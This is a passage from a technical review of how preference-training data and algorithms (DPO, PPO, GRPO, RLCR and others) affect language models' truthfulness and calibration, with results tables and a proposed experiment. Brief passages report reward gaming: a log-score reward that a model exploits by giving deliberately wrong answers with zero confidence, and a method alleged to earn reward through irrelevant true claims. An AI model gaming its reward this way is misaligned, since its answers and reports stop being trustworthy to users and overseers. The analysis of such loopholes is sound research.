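| Preference data | Factuality, DPO | Factuality, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 55.3 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 55.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
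| HH-RLHF | 55.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 55.6 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 56.0 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

The dataset accounts for 88% of the variance among the ten truthfulness scores, and the algorithm for less than 5%. The rest comes from noise and particular combinations of dataset and algorithm. These shares depend on the choice of datasets, but the algorithm's share would have to grow many times over to match the dataset's.

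The paper's main conclusion is that PPO outperforms DPO, based on an average lead of 0.7 points over six kinds of test. But PPO was less truthful than DPO on four of the five datasets. Only the 8-point gap in truthfulness on Nectar is clearly larger than the sampling error of an 817-question test.

Some of the effect of changing the data comes from changing the amount of it. DPO reached 67.4% truthfulness with 500,000 StackExchange pairs, compared with 56.2% with a smaller sample. Truthfulness also fell from 65.6% to 60.0% when HH-RLHF was reduced, but stayed at 68% when Nectar was. More pairs also mean more training steps, so the larger datasets may have helped partly by moving the model further from its starting point.

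The team used a copy of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA's prompts, so leaked test questions don't explain its lead. UltraFeedback's labels seem to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote its responses. DPO scored 58.9% with 10,000 pairs written by the strongest models, 60.6% with pairs from middling models, and 60.5% with pairs from weak models. For DPO in general, however, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses.

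The finding also doesn't necessarily conflict with the sycophancy experiments, where changing the two teachers greatly changed the result. In those experiments, one teacher wrote every chosen response and the other wrote every rejected one, so the label identified the author. In the UltraFeedback subsets, both responses came from models of similar strength.

### Newer comparisons

In November 2025, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues also compared datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on five datasets, using identical settings. One of the datasets is called ORPO, but all the training used DPO.

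| Preference data | TruthfulQA, Llama | MMLU, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | MMLU, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 | 72.4 |
| TuluDPO | 56.8 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.3 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 62.5 | 54.0 | 73.3 |
| HelpSteer | 47.4 | 62.0 | 52.3 | 72.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 56.2 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 72.8 |

TruthfulQA scores again vary more across datasets than MMLU scores do. The TruthfulQA scores span 9 points on Llama but only 2 on Qwen.

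The last row is a reason to interpret these scores cautiously. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks, yet training on it raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9 points and lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, by 10 points. The model probably didn't learn about popular myths from code. More likely, the training changed how it spreads probability over prewritten answers, since the leaderboard version of TruthfulQA scores those probabilities.

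Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a separate reward model, which agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs in the four general datasets. The reward model makes mistakes too, but with this much disagreement, the labels could still differ considerably in quality.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* held the math training data fixed and compared DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was worse by 11.5 points. The paper estimates that changing the loss function shifts scores by about 1 point, compared with 9 for switching from offline to online training. The estimate for the loss looks too low given SimPO's result. On general benchmarks, which the training data didn't cover, the trained models scored within half a point of each other. These results don't measure truthfulness, but they make a large hidden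 effect of the loss less likely.

The effect of the data can also depend on the algorithm. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), pairs that always compared the same two Qwen models worked well for DPO on common tasks but less well for IPO and SimPO. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that on the original, noisier pairs, KTO improved the model modestly while DPO's results were inconsistent. Training on pairs with injected errors instead raised DPO's average score by almost 4 points, and KTO did better still on these pairs. A comparison on the original data alone would have mainly reflected KTO's tolerance of noise.

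### Ranking responses by their facts

General preference data rewards truth only indirectly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) kept the ordinary DPO loss but replaced the human judgment with an automatic estimate of how true each response is, and they tried two such estimates.

The first is FActScore, the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supports. It works like VeriScore, which uses web search instead.

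The other estimate uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers agree, the claim scores 0.9. A response's score is the average over its claims. This works only to the extent that Llama's confidence tracks truth, so it depends on the calibration of a base model.

For each prompt, the researchers compared every pair of sampled responses and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. The table gives the average number of claims per response for Llama 2 7B.

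| Training | Right, biographies | Wrong, biographies | Right, medical | Wrong, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by checked facts | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

The share of wrong claims in biographies fell from 30% to 15% with confidence labels and to 10% with checked facts. The confidence labels mostly taught the model to leave out doubtful claims, while the checked facts also increased the number of correct ones. In Llama 1's medical answers, wrong claims rose slightly with confidence labels. Human fact-checkers confirmed the main result for Llama 1, rating 85% of claims in biographies correct after training on checked facts, up from 58%.

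Tian and colleagues measured factual accuracy but did not measure calibration. Ranking responses by the model's confidence rewards the claims in which it is already most confident, so in theory this training should also make the model more confident in its errors.

### Better responses can make a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that DPO made Llama 2 7B less factual when a better-informed model wrote the chosen responses. They gave one copy of the model access to retrieved documents, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then ran DPO with those biographies as the chosen responses and the plain model's own as the rejected ones.

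The trained model's FActScore fell to 23.5. When both responses came from the plain model and were ranked by FActScore, the trained model's score rose to 41.6. Both runs used the same loss, and the chosen responses were more accurate in the first run, yet its score was 18 points lower.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved biographies contain facts the model doesn't know, so training on them teaches it to state things it has no basis for. Consistent with this, the model trained on them with a contrastive loss wrote 48 claims per biography, compared with 34 in the retrieved versions and 36 in its own. It had learned to produce specific-sounding detail without the documents that made the detail true. SFT on the same retrieved biographies did much less damage, with a score of 35.7, which is consistent with the earlier point that a contrastive loss can push a model past its teacher.

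A second experiment, on Llama 2 70B, compared labels for general helpfulness with labels for factuality. The model itself graded responses for helpfulness, and a fact-checking system graded them for accuracy. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared responses on AlpacaEval with those of the model trained on helpfulness pairs.

| Training | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Win rate |
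|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| DPO, factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| DPO, both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

Training with DPO on helpfulness labels raised the number of wrong claims by 31%, while training with the same loss on the other set of labels lowered it by 11%. The helpfulness labels favored detail, and biographies became 22% longer. Researchers who tested only ordinary helpfulness data might have concluded that DPO causes hallucination.

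The full FLAME method also changes the SFT stage. For prompts that ask for facts, it trains on the base model's own responses instead of human ones. After DPO on both kinds of pair, the model made 25.9 correct and 28.5 incorrect claims per biography and won 51.2% of comparisons.

### Factuality training since 2024

Later methods refine the labels. A chosen response usually contains some false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as true or false and trains only on the true sentences in the chosen response and the false ones in the rejected response. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic checks to build DPO pairs of summaries, because no single check is reliable.

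Other papers use online reinforcement learning, and they too differ mostly in the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GRPO to reward recall of verified facts that the base model had already learned, which addresses the problem FLAME found. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two rewards used with GRPO. One, from Chen and colleagues, is graded and combines precision, detail and relevance. The other is all-or-nothing and penalizes a response for any factual inconsistency.

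The gains reported for these methods come from their developers' own tests and may not hold on others. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) rebuilt five of the methods and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. FactGRPO in the table is their name for Chen and colleagues' method. The precision scores come from VeriScore.

| Method | Algorithm | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, right | Biography precision |
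|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% |
| FLAME | DPO | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | KTO | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | GRPO | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | GRPO without the division | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | PPO | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 37.4% |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH's high precision means little, because its biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims each. The large drops on TruthfulQA came from two reinforcement learning methods, but reinforcement learning didn't cause them. Each method begins with its own SFT stage, and the later stage never changed accuracy on the short questions by more than 0.7 points.

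Amatya and colleagues conclude that the reward matters more than the choice between online and offline training. Their experiment can't establish this, because each method kept its own data, reward and SFT stage, and the methods produced hardly any gain. They also trained small adapters instead of the full models, ran each method once, and reproduced FactGRPO in its original setting with a tenth of the published training. The results cast doubt on how easily the published gains transfer, but they don't refute those gains.

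They also argue that FactGRPO learned to earn reward by making true but irrelevant claims. The evidence for this is mixed. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4 points and the untrained model's by 7. On general instructions, it lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13.

### Replacing human labels with AI labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that any bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the training objective. Experiments that change only the labeler could test whether these flaws distort the objective more than human bias does.

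*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback and on AI feedback. Human evaluators liked the two equally for summaries and helpful dialogue, and preferred the AI-feedback model for harmless dialogue. The models could still differ in truthfulness, because people sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood.

Ivison and colleagues also ran a closer test, using DPO on AlpacaFarm preference data labeled by people and, separately, by GPT-4. Truthfulness was 56.6% before training, 56.1% after training with human labels, and 57.7% after training with GPT-4 labels. The 1.6-point gap between the two trained models is within sampling error, and the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. Factuality was 55.3% for both.

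Across the 14 datasets, models trained on synthetic data scored about 4 points higher on truthfulness, on average, than models trained on human data. The prompts, responses and number of pairs also differed between datasets, so this gap isn't evidence about the effect of the labeler. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which was labeled entirely by people, scored 65.6%, well above the models trained on several of the synthetic datasets.

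### What can pass for an effect of the algorithm

Six things besides the loss commonly differ between two trained models, and each has produced effects as large as those people attribute to algorithms.

The five datasets in the comparison of PPO and DPO shifted truthfulness by 13 points or more. Even when every algorithm is trained on the same preference pairs, one dataset isn't enough to compare them, because the choice of dataset can favor one loss. The pairs from two Qwen models, for example, favored DPO.

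A second difference is that PPO trains on the model's own responses, while standard DPO usually trains on responses from other sources, so any harm from unfamiliar facts in those responses would look like a defect of DPO. FLAME's 18-point gap was between two models trained with DPO, so the choice of algorithm does not explain it.

Models also end up at different distances from the model they started from. A model trained with larger steps or a weaker penalty on that distance will show more of whatever the reward favors. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't equalize these distances, since $\beta$ means something different in each loss.

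An algorithm that changes only response length can appear to change accuracy, because precision favors short answers while judges who value completeness favor long ones. Length can also confound training. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on pairs ranked only by accuracy learned to write much shorter answers, because more accurate responses tend to be shorter.

One algorithm can outperform another just because it was tuned more carefully. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added a scaling parameter $\beta$ to two losses that lack one, ORPO and a relative called ASFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. After they had tuned eight losses over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, seven had win rates between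 90% and 93% on this task. On harder instructions with larger models, losses that compare two responses still beat losses that score each response separately. These win rates do not directly measure truthfulness.

Finally, the starting checkpoint and the model's size can change how the algorithms rank. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when applied to a base model, as its inventors intended. It won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%, when applied after a separate SFT stage and without its own SFT term. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SimPO was the worst of five methods on school math at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. That study used one learning rate for every method, so tuning may explain part of the reversal.

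### A design that would separate them

A fair test would vary the labels and the algorithm independently and hold the rest fixed.

1. Take one SFT model whose calibration is good, so that there is room for damage. Sample several short answers to each of a large set of factual questions, and form pairs from answers that disagree.

2. Label the same pairs in three ways: by which answer is true, by which one the model gives more often, and by coin flip. The coin flips are the indifferent labels for which theory predicts little change in confidence. A further set of human labels would show how close real preferences come to each case.

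3. On each set of labels, train with SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, with and without ORPO's SFT term. Train one reward model per set of labels and use it for PPO, for GRPO and for DPO on fresh samples. Comparing the two versions of DPO shows the effect of fresh samples, and comparing PPO with DPO on fresh samples comes closer to showing the effect of the loss.

4. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, and choose settings on held-out factual questions instead of chat quality. Save checkpoints throughout, and compare methods where their KL divergence from the SFT model is equal. Short answers make it easier to see whether that divergence comes from the answer or from its style.

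5. Measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC with both token probabilities and repeated samples, then test sycophancy and abstention on the same models. For long answers, report right and wrong claims separately, with one fixed grader and source of evidence. Amatya and colleagues found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

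If the algorithm itself matters, differences between methods should persist at equal distance under all three sets of labels. If the labels matter more, every method should become overconfident when the labels favor the model's usual answer, and the ranking of the methods should be unstable.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference such a test can detect. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires six runs per method if the standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points, as in the repeated DPO runs on hallucination, and 21 if it is 2.3 points, as on school math. Testing ten methods on three sets of labels with six seeds each would take 180 runs before tuning. That is feasible for small models, since *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* completed about 240 runs in roughly 235 GPU-hours. The whole experiment would then need to be repeated on a second model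 family, because DPO data that changed Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9 points barely changed Qwen's.

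## Training methods designed to preserve or restore calibration

Nobody has yet shown that a training method reliably preserves a base model's calibration through preference optimization, or restores it on every kind of task. Several methods work well on questions like the ones they were fitted to. Many of the most successful recent methods instead teach the model to state its confidence, without repairing the probabilities behind its answers.

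### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant $T$ and needs no retraining. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its chosen answer outscores the other by 3 on some questions and by 1 on the rest. Its confidence is $\sigma(3)=0.95$ in the first group and $\sigma(1)=0.73$ in the second. Dividing the scores by a temperature of $T=2$ shrinks the gaps to 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the confidences to 0.82 and 0.62. If the model is right 82% of the time in the first group and 62% in the second, it is now perfectly calibrated.

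AUROC stays the same, though, because every wrong answer that started at 0.95 still outranks every right answer that started at 0.73.

The best $T$ also depends on the task. If the same model is right only 60% of the time on obscure trivia when the gap is 3, calibration requires $T=7.4$, and $T=2$ leaves the model overconfident by 22 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time at the same gap on an easy test, $T=2$ makes it underconfident by 13 points.

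*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* measured how much the choice of data for fitting the temperature matters on four released models. When the temperature was fitted on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06. When it was fitted on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama 3.1 model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna 7B, and lowered it for the other two. This is a harsh test, because Alpaca's answers are free text and the test's answers are single letters.

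Rescaling stated confidence has the same problem. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted Platt scaling to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which cut ECE from 0.178 to 0.047. On three other sets of factual questions, the same correction still left average ECE at 0.294, down from 0.542. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the others, and its stated confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match.

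### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of preference-trained models to preference collapse, in which a model favors one response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Their explanation fits the theory of RLHF with a weak KL penalty, but their experiments don't test it because they never vary the amount of collapse. Their remedy, training on correct answers, could work whatever causes the overconfidence.

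They also divide models into calibratable and non-calibratable ones. The dividing threshold is the highest accuracy a given architecture could reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is calibratable, meaning it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it will have some calibration error unless its accuracy falls. If the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can reach zero ECE and stay at 50%, but a model with 70% accuracy would have to drop to 60% or lower.

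Nobody knows the threshold for any real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave finding it as an open problem. The boundary is also less sharp than the names suggest, because a model that is right on 83% of questions could reach an ECE of zero by giving every top answer a confidence of 0.83.

Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the finished model by log loss on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA. An extra penalty on calibration error made little difference, so the reported version omits it. That version is ordinary SFT, the same repair that worked after reinforcement learning in the controlled comparisons. Each cell in the table gives ECE on new questions from the same three datasets, then on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training didn't include.

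| Model | Preference training, as reported | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | DPO | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |
| Vicuna 7B | RLHF | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |

CFT also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the familiar datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the recalibrated models' answers beat the originals' in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so recalibration didn't undo the benefits of preference training.

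The table is weak evidence on whether DPO or RLHF does more harm, because the models differ in much besides their training method. Vicuna is also usually described as an SFT model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. If that is right, the comparison includes no RLHF model.

A second version of the method also trains on the wording of the questions and moves the confidence in each bin toward the accuracy measured in that bin. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge it was no more accurate than plain CFT, so most of that gain is probably specific to the three training datasets.

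*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a later paper by a team that includes several of the same researchers, reports much less encouraging results for CFT. CFT left ECE near 0.24 on all four models even when the training and test questions came from the same collection. When the training data was Alpaca, CFT tripled Vicuna's ECE, from 0.058 to 0.175. The two papers used different training settings, and Vicuna's ECE before CFT also differed, at 0.142 in the first paper and 0.058 in the second. Given this variation, the first paper's results seem to show what CFT can achieve under favorable conditions.

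CALM, the method proposed in the retest, trains at two levels. The lower level fits the model to correct answers, with an adjustable temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. The upper level sets those temperatures and offsets to maximize the spread of the model's predictions on held-out questions. After training on Alpaca, CALM had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.11 on the multiple-choice test, lower than the untreated model's in all four cases. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Spreading out predictions lowers confidence whether or not the model is overconfident, so the method depends on stopping at the right point. The researchers chose its settings by looking for the lowest ECE.

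CALM also modestly improved calibration on free-text answers. In a test on TriviaQA after training on PopQA, it lowered average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, with confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers. CFT raised average ECE to 0.111, even after tuning.

### Why a Brier term makes honesty pay

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly if the model states its confidence along with its answer. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $p$ be the chance that it is right, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. If the reward is just $c$, its average is $p$, whatever the value of $q$. Stating 10% confidence therefore earns the same average reward as stating 100%, and training doesn't push $q$ toward $p$.

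Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score, so the reward becomes $c-(q-c)^2$. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The average reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q=p$ and negative otherwise, so stating a confidence of $p$ maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.27 if it is 90%.

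The reward needs the correctness term because the Brier score alone can favor wrong answers. A model that accurately states its probability $p$ of being correct would receive $-p(1-p)$ on average, or −0.24 for that answer. It could receive zero, the maximum, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The log score has the same loophole even with the correctness reward included. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative unless $p$ is above about 0.65. Below that, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward, of zero. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution. With the log score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and got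 nothing right. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, however, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse in this way and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score.

Other results suggest that whether a reward is a proper scoring rule matters less in practice than in theory. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tried a reward based on the absolute error $|q-c|$. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by claiming 100% confidence. Yet models trained with it were about as well calibrated as models trained with proper rules. A reward based on squared error gave a much higher ECE, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

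### RLCR and Rewarding Doubt

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation, the step that makes GRPO overconfident. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs during training so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The other set used math problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of stated confidence.

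| Model | HotpotQA | Six other tests | Math | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 | 47.8% / 0.45 |
| RLVR (correctness only) | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.49 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50, as would happen if it always claimed to be certain. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69, so besides lowering the model's stated confidence, it made that confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

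Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration over RLVR comes from its reward. The comparison slightly favors RLCR, because the RLVR model was not trained to analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence. But adding the uncertainty analysis to the RLVR model's prompt reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from RLCR raised ECE only to 0.09.

RLCR halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but the remaining error was still large, averaging 0.21. It also varied widely between tasks. According to RLCR results quoted by Xi and colleagues, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 12% of the time. Damani and colleagues, who introduced RLCR, say that calibration error outside the training domain is often high.

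Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, closed the log score's loophole in another way. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. PPO trains only the confidence, with the log score as the sole reward, so the model can't learn to answer badly for a higher reward. The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on TriviaQA.

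| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Rewarding Doubt left the model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 63%. On CommonsenseQA, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training, but the confidence levels were as far off as before. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state, had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA, at 0.019, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.482.

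Both methods need questions with checkable answers, which ordinary preference data lacks. The calibrated reward models of Leng and colleagues, PPO-M and PPO-C, need only preference pairs. But when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them on TriviaQA, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and PPO-C had 0.361, both close to the untrained model's 0.346.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewards like RLCR's make accuracy and calibration conflict. If an overconfident model states somewhat higher confidence when it is right, training that makes right answers more common also makes high confidence more common, even though calibration requires lower confidence. In their proof, the gradients of the two objectives point in partly opposite directions.

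The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target while confidence moves, and the conclusion depends on this. Say a model is right half the time and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Raising its accuracy to 60% by making right answers more common raises average confidence only from 90% to 91%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. With squared error and a target that moves with accuracy, the inner product of the two gradients becomes

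$$2(\bar q-a)\left(\mathrm{Var}(c)-\mathrm{Cov}(c,q)\right),$$

where $\bar q$ is average confidence and $a$ is accuracy. This is never negative for an overconfident model, because $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and so can't vary with correctness more than correctness itself does. The conflict isn't fundamental, then, and the best possible RLCR model is both accurate and honest.

The two goals can also interfere for a more practical reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly eight times, stating 90% confidence seven times and 30% once. RLCR gives the first seven responses 0.99 points each and the last one 0.51. GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average, so it discourages the entire last response, including its correct reasoning.

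Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), avoids this by rewarding parts of the response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence statement for being close to a target. The target is a weighted average of that answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the group's answers that were right. If five of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 after a right answer and 0.31 after a wrong one.

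Qwen3-8B was trained on math and, separately, on programming. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE. The math column averages five competition-style tests, and the other two columns are programming tests. The GRPO math figures come from a model asked to state its confidence.

| Method | Math | LiveCodeBench v5 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% / 0.372 | 32.0% / 0.393 | 94.4% / 0.083 |
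| RLCR | 56.5% / 0.139 | 26.7% / 0.231 | 93.1% / 0.036 |
| DCPO | 60.8% / 0.128 | 31.4% / 0.223 | 94.7% / 0.034 |

DCPO has a better record than RLCR, mainly because it keeps accuracy higher; its calibration is only slightly better. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is mixed. On math, RLCR scores less than one point below GRPO when both models state their confidence, although GRPO reaches 60.4% when it doesn't have to. Ma and colleagues emphasize a 7-point drop on the AIME 2024 contest, but that is only about two of its 30 problems. The 5-point drop on LiveCodeBench is harder to dismiss, and Damani and colleagues didn't test programming.

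*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which also trained Qwen3-8B on math, supports the objection. After 80 steps, RLCR had the lowest ECE of the methods tested but substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

### An attempt that left confidence unchanged

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward, using GRPO with 32 responses per question. None of their configurations changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest run (437 steps), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE was 0.194 in both the first and last stretches of training.

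SFT from the same starting model reached an ECE of 0.031 with training responses whose stated confidence came from a probe. Xi and colleagues first trained the probe to predict, from the model's internal state just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. They then sampled responses from the model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, removed responses whose wording clashed with the new number, and trained on 10,000 of the rest.

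Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from replacing the model's original numbers with the probe's. In the version that started from the base model, average ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets was 0.113 with the probe's numbers and 0.522 with the original ones. It was 0.227 when the label was each question's share of correct samples. That share is a more accurate estimate of the model's accuracy than the probe's, but Xi and colleagues suggest that it is harder to learn because some of its variation doesn't correspond to anything in the model's internal state.

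Xi and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning runs as lightly tuned and conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily. This limited conclusion seems right, since RLCR did work on a similar Qwen3 model in Ma and colleagues' experiments. One possible cause is that the model rarely stated low confidence. On a wrong answer, stating 90% instead of 95% earns an extra 0.09 points, while at 95% confidence a right answer earns 1.9 points more than a wrong one. If nearly all responses state about 90%, differences in correctness will affect the reward far more than differences in confidence.

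Calibration training may work better when it starts from a model that already varies its confidence. Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an SFT model that had already learned to give a confidence score for each sentence of a long answer. Its calibration error fell from 15.2% to 9.4% after 1,500 steps and to 2.5% after 5,667.

### Preserved and taught calibration

A model can state its confidence accurately without having the calibrated output probabilities of a base model. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and these percentages match each answer's chance of being correct. Under RLCR, a response that states its true chance of being correct earns 0.36 points on average with the first answer and 0.16 with the second. The ideal RLCR model therefore always gives the first answer and states 60% confidence. That stated confidence is calibrated,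 but a researcher who sampled ten answers would find them all the same and infer a confidence of 100%.

This matters to anyone who uses agreement or token probabilities to catch errors, or who wants a model to produce the full range of plausible answers. Conversely, CFT can correct the probabilities of answer letters without changing how often the model writes "I'm certain".

| Method | Confidence it calibrates | Where ECE improved | Where it failed or did harm |
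|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities | Multiple choice, fitted on similar questions | Two of four models when fitted on general instructions |
| CFT | Answer-letter probabilities | Multiple choice, including one new dataset | Trivia in free text; multiple choice after training on Alpaca, for two of four models |
| CALM | Letter probabilities and sampled agreement | Multiple choice; trivia on average | Large loss of accuracy on one model |
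| RLCR | Stated | Questions with documents, math, programming; partly on other tasks | Trivia, in one lightly tuned attempt |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated | Trivia, medical exams | No improvement in ECE on CommonsenseQA |
| DCPO | Stated | Math, programming | None reported, but no tests on factual recall |
| SFT on probe estimates | Stated | Trivia, multiple-choice knowledge | The probe's probabilities didn't carry over to math |

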